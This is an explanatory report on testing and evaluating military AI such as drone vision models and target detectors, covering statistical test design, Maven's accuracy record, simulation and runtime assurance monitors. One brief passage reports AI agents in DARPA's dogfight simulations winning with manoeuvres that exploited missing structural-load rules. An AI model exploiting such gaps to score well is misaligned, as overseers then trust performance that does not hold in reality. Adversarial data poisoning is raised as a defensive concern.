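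Even six factors with four levels each give 4⁶, or 4,096, combinations, which is too many to fly. A covering array is a much shorter list of flights in which every pair of levels from different factors appears at least once. The six factors form 15 pairs with 16 combinations each, or 240, and a single flight covers 15 of them. Covering all 240 therefore takes at least 16 flights, and about 20 are enough.

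*Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the justification for this. NIST's studies found that one or two factors triggered most software failures, that progressively fewer failures needed three or more, and that all or nearly all involved six at most. In a web server described in LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing*, though, about 40 per cent of the failures were caused by a single value and another 30 per cent by a pair, so pairwise tests could have missed the remaining 30 per cent or so. NIST recommends covering combinations of four to six factors for strong assurance. Covering all six of the drone's factors at once would mean flying all 4,096 combinations.

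Suppose the drone fails only when the sun is low, the road is wet and the vehicle is white. Twenty flights can cover at most 400 of the 1,280 possible combinations of three conditions, so there is a good chance that no flight tests this one. Testing it once may not be enough either, because a vision model may miss a vehicle on only half its attempts in the same conditions, and a single flight would then look normal half the time.

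*M$^3$-Test* (2026), a paper on testing models that answer questions about images, points out that the choice of factors determines what a covering array guarantees. If the drone's testers treat "weather" as one factor with the levels clear, haze, rain and low sun, no flight on their list will combine rain with low sun, even if the list covers every pair.

### Stopping early

Sequential testing lets the results determine when to stop. If a drone fails the first six of 80 planned flights, testers will learn little by flying the other 74. *A Review of Sequential Analysis* (Wojton, Medlin and colleagues, 2020) traces the method to a wartime problem in testing anti-aircraft guns, which the mathematician Abraham Wald solved for the US Navy in 1943. American officials thought the method useful enough to keep secret from the enemy for a time.

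Wald's test compares two hypotheses after every trial. Suppose the army wants to accept a drone that succeeds 90 per cent of the time and reject one that succeeds 80 per cent, with a 10 per cent risk of error either way. A success is 0.9/0.8 times as likely with the 90 per cent drone as with the 80 per cent drone, and a failure is half as likely. On a logarithmic scale, each success adds one point and each failure subtracts about six. The testers accept the drone at about 19 points and reject it at about −19, so 19 successes or four failures in a row from the first flight would end the test. The test takes about 50 flights on average, while a test of fixed length with the same risks needs about 80.

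The saving is smallest when the drone's true rate lies between the two hypotheses, because the score then drifts without reaching either limit. Wojton and colleagues cite a military handbook's advice to budget for the maximum length of the test rather than the expected length. They find the method underused in the Pentagon, partly because test plans fix the number of runs early and scoring a run can take longer than the gap before the next. They also see autonomous systems as a promising use, since each round of flights could guide the next.

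Testers have to set the stopping rule before the trials begin. If they apply an ordinary significance test with a 5 per cent error rate after each of five batches of flights and stop at the first favourable result, their real error rate is about 14 per cent.

### Growth curves

Developers fix faults between trials, so an average over the whole programme can understate what the latest version can do. According to the National Research Council, reliability growth models estimate how reliability improves with the amount of testing. *Crow-AMSAA (NHPP)*, a technical reference from the software company ReliaSoft, names the Duane and Crow-AMSAA models as the most frequently used. Both start from the observation that the average time between failures tends to follow a straight line when plotted against total test time on logarithmic axes.

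In the Crow-AMSAA model, the expected number of failures by time t is λtᵝ. If β is below 1, failures are becoming rarer. Suppose the drone has 20 failures in its first 100 flight hours and 46 by hour 400. The drone averages 8.7 hours between failures over the whole period, and β is about 0.6. The model's estimate at hour 400 is 8.7 / 0.6, or 14.5 hours between failures. If the developers then stop making changes, the model predicts that failures will continue at that rate.

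Reliability growth models suit a programme that can fix a fault, such as a loose connector, without changing the rest of the machine. Retraining a vision model changes its behaviour everywhere, and a version that handles snow better may handle villages worse. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that growth models describe overall trends and that a new version need not be better than the last. It concludes that a self-driving car needs some new road testing for each version. The Department of Defense says that most growth models don't account for changes in the environment. This is a serious limitation even for ordinary equipment, because systems often appear much more reliable in developmental tests than in operational ones, according to the National Research Council's panel. An army can use a growth model to plan when the drone might be ready for its next trial, but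 should not use it as grounds for accepting the drone.

### Carrying evidence over from an older version

The 120 flights with the old vision model are still useful because the airframe, radio and flight controller have not changed, but they should count for less than new flights because the vision model is the change that matters most. Bayesian statistics allows this. It starts from a stated belief, called a prior, and updates it with new data. *hdbayes* (2025), a paper on statistical software, describes the power prior, which gives older data a weight between 0 and 1. At 0 the analyst ignores the old data, and at 1 each old trial counts as much as a new one. For simple success counts, the analyst multiplies the old successes and failures by the weight and adds the results to the new counts.

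The table combines the old version's 112 successes in 120 flights with the new version's 12 in 14, and assumes that all success rates were equally likely before any flights.

| Weight on old flights | Flights counted | Estimated success rate | Probability that the rate is at least 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 81% | 18% |
| 0.25 | 44 | 89% | 47% |
| 0.5 | 74 | 91% | 63% |
| 1 | 134 | 92% | 80% |

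The answer depends mostly on the weight given to the old data, and 14 flights cannot show which weight is right. An analyst can let the data help set it, but *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (2022) shows that under common assumptions the weight never reaches one, however well the old and new data agree. With enough conflicting data, it can fall to zero. This errs on the side of caution. An analyst who chooses the weight by hand should do so before seeing the new results, and engineers should justify it by what changed in the software.

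*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) calculates how much such beliefs change the number of test miles a self-driving car needs. Under the zero-failure rule, a car must drive 275 million miles without a fatal accident to show with 95 per cent confidence that it causes no more fatal accidents per mile than American drivers. In the paper's method, the assessor states a limited belief, and the calculation uses the most pessimistic full set of beliefs consistent with it. An assessor who starts out 90 per cent sure that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers needs 69 million miles, while one who is only 10 per cent sure needs 476 million.

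They then supposed that a car had driven the 69 million miles and received a software update. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further miles. At 99 per cent certainty it needs about 19 million, and at 80 per cent about 170 million, which is more than the old version needed. The assessor had strong grounds to trust the old design, but trusts the new one only because it is probably no worse than the old. A drone with a 90 per cent target needs far fewer trials, but small doubts about an update can matter just as much. Repeating old tests after an update, known as regression testing, can reduce those doubts.

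DOT&E permits testers to combine data from different events but forbids simply pooling them into an average. The test plan must state beforehand where the data come from, what conditions are acceptable and how the testers will score failures. In one of its examples, a Bayesian test that allows one failure takes 2,940 miles of driving and has a 5 per cent risk of rejecting a good system, compared with 7,780 miles and a 58 per cent risk for the classical test. The Bayesian test's advantage comes from earlier evidence, so it is only as sound as that evidence. These rules will matter more if the Pentagon carries out its current plans. In its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), DOT&E promised to overhaul test policy and draw on data from contractors' tests and from early versions in use. It also continued to support design of experiments.

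### Where the formulas fail for AI

*Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) applies the clean-trial approach to learned models that sort inputs into two classes. It assumes for convenience that every run has the same chance of failure. In the field, a drone's chance of failure depends on the scene, and consecutive flights often share a scene.

Suppose the army made its 120 flights over 12 days, ten a day, and flights on the same day had similar light and the same route. If the correlation between the outcomes of two flights on the same day is 0.3, the 120 flights provide about as much information as 120 / (1 + 9 × 0.3), or 32, independent ones. The 95 per cent interval around the 93 per cent success rate then widens from about 87–97 per cent to about 79–99 per cent. Using a different drone for each flight would test more motors and batteries, but it would not solve this problem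 because every drone would run the same vision model.

Shared failures matter in use too. A commander might send three drones, each with a 90 per cent chance of finding the vehicle. If their failures come entirely from conditions that all three share, such as a low sun, they will all miss it in one mission in ten, rather than the one in a thousand the commander might expect.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, found that assuming tests are independent can make assessments "extremely optimistic". Their companion paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), describes an assessor who begins 75 per cent sure that a safety system fails at most once in 100,000 demands, and wants to be confident that it fails at most once in 10,000. If the tests are independent,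 every success raises the assessor's confidence, but if the assessor allows for the possibility that successes cluster together, confidence rises and then falls as the run of successes grows. A very long run without failures could mean that the system is good, but it could also mean that the tests were too easy or that the testers missed failures.

The fall comes from a deliberately pessimistic method, so it doesn't show that clean runs are a bad sign in general. It also disappears if the system is simple enough that it may have no faults, as a nuclear reactor's protection software might. Salako and Zhao don't allow for that possibility in self-driving cars, which rely on machine learning, and doing so would be hard to justify for the drone's vision model. The drone's testers could include some flights they expect to fail, to check that their course and scoring can detect a failure.

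The formulas also assume that trials are a random sample of the missions the system will fly. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) proposes modelling how often each kind of situation will occur and drawing test cases at random from that model. By its formula, measuring a failure rate near 10 per cent to within 3 percentage points takes about 430 cases. If existing tests cover situations in the wrong proportions, evaluators can reweight the results. Suppose 100 of the drone's flights were in open country, with 98 successes, and 20 were in villages, with 14 successes. The total is the same 112 successes in 120 flights as before. If the unit expects to fly half its missions in villages, the reweighted success rate is 84 per cent, which is below the requirement. With only 20 village flights, the success rate there could plausibly be from 46 to 88 per cent.

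The operator of a self-driving taxi can estimate the weights from traffic records. Nobody has such records for a future war, and the opponent influences the weights. By the same formula, testers would need 2,995 random flights to have a 95 per cent chance of finding a weak spot that occurs once in 1,000 flights. An opponent who finds it once can recreate it on every mission, which is another reason to look for the worst case separately.

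### Measuring adequacy for learned models

Researchers have tried to judge whether a test set is good enough without relying on the number of trials. Programmers have long measured the share of a program's statements or branches that their tests run. *Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage* (2026) describes counterparts for neural networks. Neuron coverage measures how much of the network's internal activity the tests trigger, and surprise adequacy measures how far test inputs differ from the training data. In mutation testing, testers insert faults on purpose and count how many their tests detect.

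A high neuron coverage score would not be a good reason to stop testing. *M$^3$-Test* cites an evaluation in which raising neuron coverage did not necessarily reveal more defects, so it judges test sets by the failures they expose. It starts from requests that the model handles correctly, changes the image or the text, and looks for wrong answers. The drone's testers could do the same by repeating successful flights with a different sun angle or a second van.

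*Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (2024) describes an experiment with test images chosen to cover every combination of two, three and then four properties. The test set resembled the training data less as coverage became stricter, because rare combinations appeared about as often as common ones. The paper concludes that such sets cannot reproduce the quality figures that a developer reports. That is a reason to use one test set sampled to match expected use, for estimating the success rate, and another built for combinatorial coverage, for finding combinations the system handles badly. Simulation can supply many of the extra trials for both, if it represents the real conditions well enough.

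### Cheap, expendable systems

An army might reasonably accept less evidence for a cheap drone that it expects to lose. If the drone fails, the unit can send another, and people may die while the army waits for a long test to finish. Eight flights without a failure can show 80 per cent reliability with 80 per cent confidence, compared with 29 for 90 per cent reliability with 95 per cent confidence. DOT&E sets no default level of acceptable test risk and asks each programme to justify its own. It also warns against reliability requirements that exceed a weapon's working life. A 99 per cent chance of completing a two-hour flight implies an average of 199 hours between failures, which DOT&E considers unreasonable for a bomb that will never fly for more than 50 hours.

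The army could also build up evidence in stages. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) makes this argument for airliners. An aircraft type might make about 1,000 test flights before certification, far too few to predict how it will perform over the hundreds of millions of flights it may make in service. Regulators initially need confidence only in the small fleet that will fly in, say, the first six months. If those flights go well, they provide evidence for flying a larger fleet in the next six months. The army could give the drone to one company before a brigade, as long as the company records each flight and its software version.

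But a cheap drone is also cheap to test. Destroying a $1,000 drone in each of 59 trials costs $59,000 in drones, while destroying a $1 million missile in each costs $59 million in missiles. Sending several drones to make up for poor reliability also helps less if they share a vision model. The National Research Council found that urgency often led the Pentagon to field systems without showing that they were reliable enough.

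A drone's price does not limit the harm it can do. If an army flies 5,000 missions with a drone that follows the wrong vehicle 2 per cent of the time, it will collect about 100 false records, and someone may act on them. The case for accepting weaker evidence therefore applies to whether the drone completes its mission, and much less to whether it follows the wrong vehicle or leaves the permitted area. For some of those failures, the army can use runtime assurance, in which a simpler, trusted monitor takes over when the AI component leaves safe limits. The Department of Defense says a validated monitor reduces the evidence needed for the rest of the system. A boundary monitor can turn the drone back at the edge of the permitted area, but it cannot tell one white van from another, so the army still needs enough flights to measure how often the drone follows the wrong one.

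## Testing a target recognition model on data

The drone's vision model is the part most likely to pick the wrong van. If testers have access to the model, they can count its mistakes on stored images whose contents they know. The Department of Defense warns that in some systems the government cannot run the model on images of its choice. Testers then have to look for the typical failures of machine learning in the complete system.

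The drone looks for a vehicle that an operator has already marked. Searching a large area, where almost nothing is a target, is harder for a model. Suppose the army also wants a detector that searches aerial images for mobile rocket launchers and raises an alert for each one it finds.

### Images the developer has not seen

Developers train a model on some images and use others, called validation data, to compare versions. Scores on either set are too high, because the developers fitted the model to those images. The Department of Defense describes a common practice of setting aside 10 to 30 per cent of the data for testing. Developers may use some of this test data themselves, while outside testers keep one or more independent sets.

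Suppose the army has 20,000 video frames from 40 flights. If the developers shuffle the frames before splitting them into training and test sets, nearly every test frame will have a close copy in the training data, taken a fraction of a second apart. The detector can then score well by memorizing the scene. Splitting the frames by flight prevents this, but all 40 flights may have used the same camera over the same valley in the same month. To find out whether the detector works elsewhere, the army needs another test set from other places, sensors and seasons.

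A test set also becomes less reliable the more it is used. Suppose 100 competing detectors would each find 80 per cent of launchers in the long run, and the army tests them all on the same 200 pictures of launchers. If their errors are unrelated, the best one will score about 87 per cent by luck. The army should therefore test the winner again on images that were not used to choose it, which is easier if the government owns some that no developer has seen.

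Project Maven, a Pentagon programme, began in 2017 by using AI to find objects in drone footage. According to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book about the programme, more than 1,500 algorithms were narrowed to about two dozen for use in Ukraine.

### Checking the labels

Testers score the detector against labels, which people usually add by hand and sometimes get wrong. If the images show 100 launchers and the labellers marked only 90, a detector that finds all 100 will appear to have raised ten false alarms. If the same labellers prepared the training images, the detector may have learned to miss the same kinds of launcher they do, and would then get a perfect score despite missing them. Two people can label a sample independently to show how often they disagree. For some images, testers can be sure what is there because they parked the vehicles themselves.

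Manson, a Bloomberg reporter, described Maven's difficulties with labels in a 2026 interview with The Wire China. The programme first used volunteers from the armed services, who were inconsistent and sometimes so frustrated that they wrote expletives on the images. It then tried several companies, with mixed results. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial imagery for the US government and oversees part of Maven, now has a $700 million contract for labelling alone.

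The test set also needs pictures without launchers, especially of fuel tankers, mobile cranes and other things that look like launchers. Pierson (2026), a former director for analysis at the NGA, writes in *Sensing the Threat* that such negative examples often matter as much as positive ones. A model trained on too few of them may report its target in many pictures that don't contain it. The Department of Defense calls this "giraffing", after models that report giraffes in pictures without any because their training data contained too many giraffes.

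### Recall, precision and false alarms

Suppose the images contain 100,000 objects, of which 100 are launchers, or one in 1,000.

| | Launchers | Other objects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector raises an alert | 95 | 999 | 1,094 |
| Detector raises no alert | 5 | 98,901 | 98,906 |

Recall is the share of launchers that the detector finds, here 95 per cent. The false alarm rate is the share of other objects that trigger an alert, here 1 per cent. Precision is the share of alerts that are correct, here 95 out of 1,094, or about 9 per cent. Accuracy is the share of all objects that the detector classifies correctly. It is 99 per cent, but is useless here because a detector that never raised an alert would score 99.9 per cent.

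Precision is low because other objects outnumber launchers by 999 to 1. The detector is 95 times as likely to flag a launcher as another object (95 per cent divided by 1 per cent), so an alert raises the odds that an object is a launcher from 1:999 to 95:999. If half the objects in the test set had been launchers, the same detector would have had a precision of 99 per cent. Testers should therefore report recall and the false alarm rate, and calculate precision for the mix of objects that the unit expects to meet.

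A commander who fired at every alert would hit 999 other objects along with the 95 launchers. The detector is still useful for deciding where to look. At 30 seconds per object, analysts would need about 830 hours to check all 100,000 objects but only nine hours to check the alerts. If they checked only the alerts, they would not find the five launchers the detector missed.

The commander can also improve precision by searching where launchers are more common. If other intelligence points to an area where one object in 20 is a launcher, 83 per cent of the alerts will be correct. In the podcast *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson reports a similar argument about war at sea. If civilian ships have had time to leave an area, a model that can tell only that a vessel is present may be good enough. The arithmetic supports this only if the civilians have left,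 which an image test cannot establish. The model would also endanger friendly ships.

A second detector can greatly improve precision. If it has the same recall and false alarm rate as the first, and its errors are unrelated, about 90 launchers and ten other objects will pass both. Precision rises to 90 per cent, while recall falls to 90 per cent. But a second model trained on the same images will often mistake the same fuel tanker for a launcher. If it passes 30 per cent of the first detector's false alarms, precision reaches only 23 per cent. Radar is therefore likely to be a better second check than another model using the same camera. A human analyst may be better still, depending on how much operators come to rely on the alerts.

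To reach 90 per cent precision without a second check, the detector could raise a false alarm for only about one object in 9,500. By the zero-failure rule, testers would need about 28,000 independent objects with no false alarms to show this with 95 per cent confidence. Testing on that many stored images might be feasible, though making that many flights would not be.

Most detectors give each object a score and raise an alert above a threshold. Suppose a higher threshold lowers recall to 80 per cent and the false alarm rate to 0.1 per cent. The detector then finds 80 launchers and raises about 100 false alarms, for a precision of 44 per cent. The higher threshold might suit a unit choosing what to strike, while one that must warn a city of an attack might prefer the lower threshold. Testers should fix the threshold before the final test.

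The Department of Defense warns against relying on a combined score such as F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. A detector with 90 per cent precision and 60 per cent recall has an F1 of 72 per cent, and so does one with the two figures reversed, even though the second would raise more false alarms and miss fewer targets on the same data.

Testers often have no natural way to count the "other objects" in real images, since a shadow or a patch of rock can set off an alert. They can count false alarms per square kilometre instead. Maven was still making ten incorrect detections per square kilometre long after its deployment in Ukraine, according to *Point, click, destroy*.

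### New places and new weather

Testers should also break the results down by sensor, viewing angle, background, season and weather, with enough launchers in each group to give a useful estimate. A model that does well in every group can still perform poorly under distribution shift, when the images in use differ from those in training and testing. *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a chapter of a National Academies expert committee's report on AI testing in the Department of the Air Force (DAF), calls it "a certainty" that deployed models will meet conditions absent from their training data.

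Maven's models succeeded 70 per cent of the time in Afghanistan but only 30 per cent in the Philippines, where people stood against green jungle instead of dusty ground. In Ukraine, Manson told The Wire China, detection scores fell to between 10 and 30 per cent. The models performed poorly in snow and could not tell an intact tank from one that had lost its turret, so they were no use for assessing damage. The Americans collected new satellite images, including pictures of the Russian column on the road to Kyiv, and had the vendors retrain the models. Scores recovered, but this took time, and delays are most dangerous to an army in the early days of a war.

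Testers can estimate beforehand how much recall will drop in a new region by having the developers leave one region out of the training data, testing the model there, and repeating this for each region. If recall falls from 95 per cent to about 60 each time, the army should expect a similar fall in the next new region. The estimate is rough with only three or four regions, and the new region may differ more from the training regions than they do from one another.

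Once the detector is in use, software can compare incoming images with the test data and warn when the new images differ. This could reveal that the ground is now white, but not how many launchers the detector is missing. To find that out, someone has to label new images.

### Confidence and calibration

Many models give a confidence score with each answer. A model is well calibrated if these scores match how often it is right, so that about 90 of every 100 answers given 90 per cent confidence are correct.

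In December 2021 the Air Force disclosed that an experimental target recognition program was poorly calibrated on data from a second sensor. The program had done well with data from the first sensor, which looked for a single surface-to-surface missile from a slanting angle. The second sensor looked for several missiles from almost directly above. Major General Daniel Simpson said the program was right perhaps 25 per cent of the time on the new data but was "confident that it was right 90 percent of the time", according to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. He blamed the training data. The angle and the number of missiles changed together, so the experiment does not show which caused the failure, but it does show that a model's confidence may stay high when it is used outside its operating envelope.

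To test calibration, testers group answers by stated confidence and compare each group with the share that were correct. Suppose the launcher detector raises 200 alerts with about 90 per cent confidence, of which 168 are correct, and 100 with about 70 per cent confidence, of which 55 are correct. The gaps are 6 and 15 percentage points. Weighting each gap by its number of alerts gives the expected calibration error:

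(200/300) × 6 + (100/300) × 15 = 9 percentage points

Developers can often correct overconfidence by using fresh data to adjust the confidence scores, but the correction holds only under similar conditions. Even a change in the mix of objects can undo it. On a test set that is half launchers, 99 per cent of the detector's alerts would be correct, so a confidence score of 99 per cent for every alert would be well calibrated. In the field, where one object in 1,000 is a launcher, only 9 per cent of those alerts would be correct, even if launchers and other objects looked just as they did in the test.

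A well-calibrated detector can still be useless. If 0.1 per cent of objects were launchers, a detector that gave every object a 0.1 per cent chance of being one would be perfectly calibrated but would find none of them. According to Pierson, there is little doctrine on how to handle confidence scores in operations, so a unit may receive an alert marked "87 per cent" with no rule for how to respond.

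### What is public about Maven's accuracy

In Somalia in 2017, Maven's early models labelled clouds as flying school buses. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, recounts from Manson's book that more than half of the models' detections were wrong even after they had begun to help operators there. The Maven team struggled to tell whether the models were better or worse than people, because nobody had measured how well people did.

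According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data published by Bloomberg in 2024 showed that Maven correctly identified objects about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and less than 30 per cent of the time in bad weather or poor visibility. These figures do not include false alarms, so a commander could not use them to work out how many alerts are likely to be correct.

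Maven's developers reasonably objected to such comparisons because a model can search far more territory than people can, and people can then check what it finds. If analysts find 84 per cent of the tanks in the images they examine but have time for only a tenth of the images, they find about 8 per cent of all the tanks. A model that examines every image could find 60 per cent. In 2022, the satellite company Maxar estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its imagery, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. The argument is weaker for a decision about a single strike, where analysts have time to look at the image.

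No current accuracy scores for Maven appear to be public. The 2026 CSIS explainer gives figures for Maven's speed and scale, including that it helped strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, but none for its accuracy. According to Defense Daily's *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA’s Whitworth Says*, the NGA's director has said that computer vision helped analysts go through 40 per cent more imagery in a year. That figure measures volume, and it would rise even if the extra alerts were mostly wrong. Kraus notes that the programme has been exempt from freedom of information requests for years.

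The NGA has begun to assess models against a common standard. It announced a pilot scheme for accrediting them in August 2024, according to DefenseScoop's *NGA launches new pilot program to standardize computer vision model accreditation* (2024). MeriTalk reported that by 2025 the agency had accredited two models, one of them from Maven, and had created a standard "model card" for describing models. The accredited models' scores do not seem to be public.

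Pierson considers computer vision mature and blames its slow adoption mainly on institutions. Manson says that a Maven model can now recognise a Chinese destroyer, but that accuracy on ships is still unsatisfactory and automatic target recognition "has not been successful" on the attack drones she investigated. They may both be right, since finding changes in satellite images for an analyst to check is easier than identifying a ship from a small drone. Most of the published figures, including those in the Bloomberg report, come from Manson's reporting, so they don't independently confirm one another. The 60 per cent figure is also too old to describe models that vendors have since retrained.

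### Rare targets, decoys and camouflage

The most important targets are often the ones with the fewest images. If the army has 30 images of a new launcher and the detector finds it in 29, its measured recall is 97 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 83 to nearly 100. That interval is too narrow if the 30 images show the same three vehicles. Developers of driverless cars can film more pedestrians, but photographing Chinese or Russian missiles from every angle is much harder, according to Defense One.

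Developers often fill the gap with synthetic images. The Department of Defense warns that a model trained on synthetic images will work in the field only if they share the relevant patterns with real ones, and that usually nobody knows beforehand which patterns are relevant. It suggests comparing the two kinds of image statistically and checking whether the model performs differently on them. Testers should also report the scores on real and synthetic images separately, because if the same software drew the launchers for training and testing, the detector may have learned to recognise the software's style.

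Before it scores a test, the army has to decide whether to label decoys as targets. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* reports that soldiers in a 2020 American exercise used an algorithm to find an inflatable tank in satellite images. That was a success if the aim was to locate things shaped like tanks, but it would be a false alarm if the aim was to choose targets in a war. The army also has to decide how specific the labels should be. Pierson writes that analysts often need to know only that a vehicle is a tank, whereas targeting may require telling a T-72 from a T-90.

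Opponents will also camouflage and modify their equipment, and may try to corrupt the data developers use for retraining. A score on ordinary images will therefore probably overstate how well the detector would work against an opponent who knows about it. The army can ask a separate team to prepare images of disguised vehicles and decoys, withhold them from the developer, and report the results separately. Those results cover only the kinds of deception the team thought of, so the set will need new examples as opponents change their methods.

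### From images to the mission

A model that scores well on single images may not perform well on video. Suppose a detector finds a vehicle in 95 per cent of frames and the camera records 30 frames a second. If the misses are random, the vehicle's label will disappear once or twice a second on average. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), Manson explains that Maven's first models in Somalia examined each frame separately. The labels flickered, the models picked up everything, and the analysts soon stopped using them.

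*Evolution of Test and Evaluation in Future AI-Based DAF Systems* (2023), another chapter of the National Academies' Air Force report, calls it a "fundamental and persistent challenge" to decide what requirements to test a model against, first alone and then inside a larger system. The committee concluded that designers, testers and users have to work together far more closely and continuously than in traditional testing. It also found that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for testing, acquiring and sustaining AI, and that nobody below the service's top leaders had the authority to make the necessary changes.

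Those findings are from 2023, and the Pentagon has published much more guidance since. But in February 2025 it noted that it still had no published procedures for accrediting machine learning models and no official guidance on accrediting the data behind them.

Recorded video also cannot fully test a drone that steers by what it sees, because the next frame is the same whatever the drone's vision model decides. In flight, if the model picks the wrong van, the drone will turn to follow it and the camera will show a different scene.

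## Simulation, range tests and flight tests

In a simulator, unlike in recorded video, the scene changes when the drone turns. The simulator calculates where everything is, draws what the camera would see, passes the image to the drone's software and moves the simulated drone according to the software's commands.

### From the simulator to the aircraft

Testers usually start with everything simulated and replace the simulated parts with real ones in stages.

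| Stage | What is real | A fault it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Pure simulation | Ideally, the drone's own software | The drone follows the wrong van after a bridge |
| Hardware in the loop | The drone's computer as well, and sometimes its camera | The vision model runs too slowly on a small processor |
| Live and simulated elements mixed | An aircraft in flight, with simulated vehicles or opponents | Gusts upset a tracker that worked in simulation |
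| Substitute vehicle | A different, well-understood aircraft carrying the software | The software cannot cope with noise from real sensors |
| The drone itself | Everything except, usually, the enemy | The motor interferes with the drone's own antenna |

A computer that simulates a 20-minute mission at 50 times normal speed can complete 3,600 missions a day. Some autonomy software runs only at normal speed, which cuts the number to 72.

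Hardware-in-the-loop testing mainly checks timing. Suppose the vision model takes 0.03 seconds per image on a developer's workstation and 0.3 seconds on the drone's processor. At 20 metres a second, the drone travels 6 metres before it can react, instead of 0.6.

The Pentagon calls testing that mixes real and simulated elements "live, virtual and constructive". Live elements are real equipment, virtual ones are simulators with people at the controls, and constructive ones are entirely computer-generated. For example, a drone might fly over an empty field while a computer adds vans to its video feed and a soldier in a simulator drives one of them. Testers can then stage a near-collision without risking an actual collision. The Pentagon advises starting with mostly constructive elements and adding virtual and live ones as the system matures.

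Testing software on a substitute vehicle lets testers separate faults in the software from faults in a new airframe. For aircraft, the department suggests starting with simulated physics, then moving to a small drone, a modified fighter and finally the intended aircraft. Results from a substitute apply to the intended aircraft only to the extent that the two turn, sense and compute alike.

### Checking the simulator against flights

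Suppose the army wants the simulator to predict how long the drone takes to find a marked vehicle again. Testers fly 20 missions, measure the wind, the light and the vehicles' positions, and enter these into the simulator to repeat the missions. They should leave out any flights that developers used to adjust the simulator, just as they would not test a detector on its training images.

The Department of Defense recommends comparing the spread of the results as well as the average. Suppose the drone must find the vehicle within 60 seconds on at least 90 per cent of missions. The real drone takes 42 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 15 seconds, and the simulated one takes 40 seconds, with a standard deviation of 5. The averages are close, but if the times follow a normal distribution, the simulated drone almost never takes longer than 60 seconds, while the real one does on about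 12 per cent of missions and so fails the requirement.

Even if the spread agrees too, the comparison supports the simulator only in similar conditions. Suppose testers flew all 20 missions over dry roads under a high sun. A simulator that cannot draw glare from a wet road could match every flight, but it would predict that the drone works equally well at dawn after rain. Errors can also cancel out. If the simulator draws vehicles too sharply but makes the drone turn too slowly, it may predict the right times in open country but not in a village, where the drone turns more often. Testers also cannot safely interpolate between the conditions they flew in.

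A model trained in a simulator may also learn to exploit the simulator's errors. In DARPA's air combat programme, AI agents consistently beat human pilots in simulation. But the programme's manager, Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, explained in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* that the simulations had no rules against overloading the aircraft's structure. The developers added such rules before the live flights. Some of the earlier wins may have depended on manoeuvres that would have damaged a real jet.

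Testers can learn more from a flight if they write down the simulator's prediction beforehand, especially for conditions in which nobody has checked the simulator. They can rarely make such predictions for enemy equipment. According to DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources*, the Pentagon's main rivals develop weapons faster than it can develop validated, detailed models of them. Recent shipboard electronic warfare programmes had only two threat models validated by the intelligence community.

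### Searching for failures near the edge

When simulation conditions are chosen at random, most runs test easy cases. An automated search concentrates on conditions where a small change alters the result. Suppose a simulated drone succeeds in still air and fails in a wind of 12.8 metres a second. A program can test the midpoint between those wind speeds, keep the half of the range in which success turns to failure, and repeat. Seven runs locate the boundary to within 0.1 metres a second, while testing the whole range in steps of 0.1 would take more than 120.

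When there are more factors, or the same conditions give varying results, the program fits a rough statistical model to the first runs. It then chooses new cases where the model's predictions change fastest, and refits the model. Testers then fly a few real missions on either side of the predicted boundary.

The halving method assumes there is only one boundary. If the drone also fails in a narrow band around 5 metres a second, the search may never test that band, so some runs should still be random. The search can also find faults in the simulator, such as vans that drive through each other. Testers should therefore try to reproduce a failure in flight, or at least on real hardware, before the manufacturer redesigns the drone.

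### Runtime assurance step by step

Runtime assurance can reduce the risk of flying near an aircraft's limits. Air forces already use similar systems to protect human pilots. When the F-16's automatic ground-collision system predicts a crash, it takes control, rolls the wings level and pulls up.

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a gentler system called Guardrails, which shares control with the pilot. They tested it on the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses for research. The engineers gave the system a mathematical model of the aircraft, a backup manoeuvre (a level 180-degree turn), and safety limits written as quantities that must not fall below zero, such as the aircraft's height above a floor. The system then repeats these steps throughout the flight:

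1. It reads the aircraft's position, speed and attitude.
2. It predicts the path the aircraft would take if it began the backup manoeuvre immediately.
3. It finds the smallest safety margin along that path and checks that the aircraft could complete the turn.
4. It uses the result to set a number, λ, between 0 and 1, which determines how much of the backup command to mix in.

In its simplest form, the mixture is

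command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

λ is 0 far from any limit, and the pilot notices nothing. It rises towards 1 as the margin shrinks and falls again when the pilot turns away.

The prediction matters because a fast aircraft needs more room to turn. The radius of a level turn is V² / (g tan φ), where V is the speed, φ the bank angle and g the acceleration due to gravity. At 200 metres a second and a 60-degree bank, the radius is about 2.4 kilometres, so a jet flying straight at a boundary must start turning at least that far away. At half the speed it needs only 0.6 kilometres. A fixed warning distance long enough for a fast aircraft would be needlessly long for a slow one.

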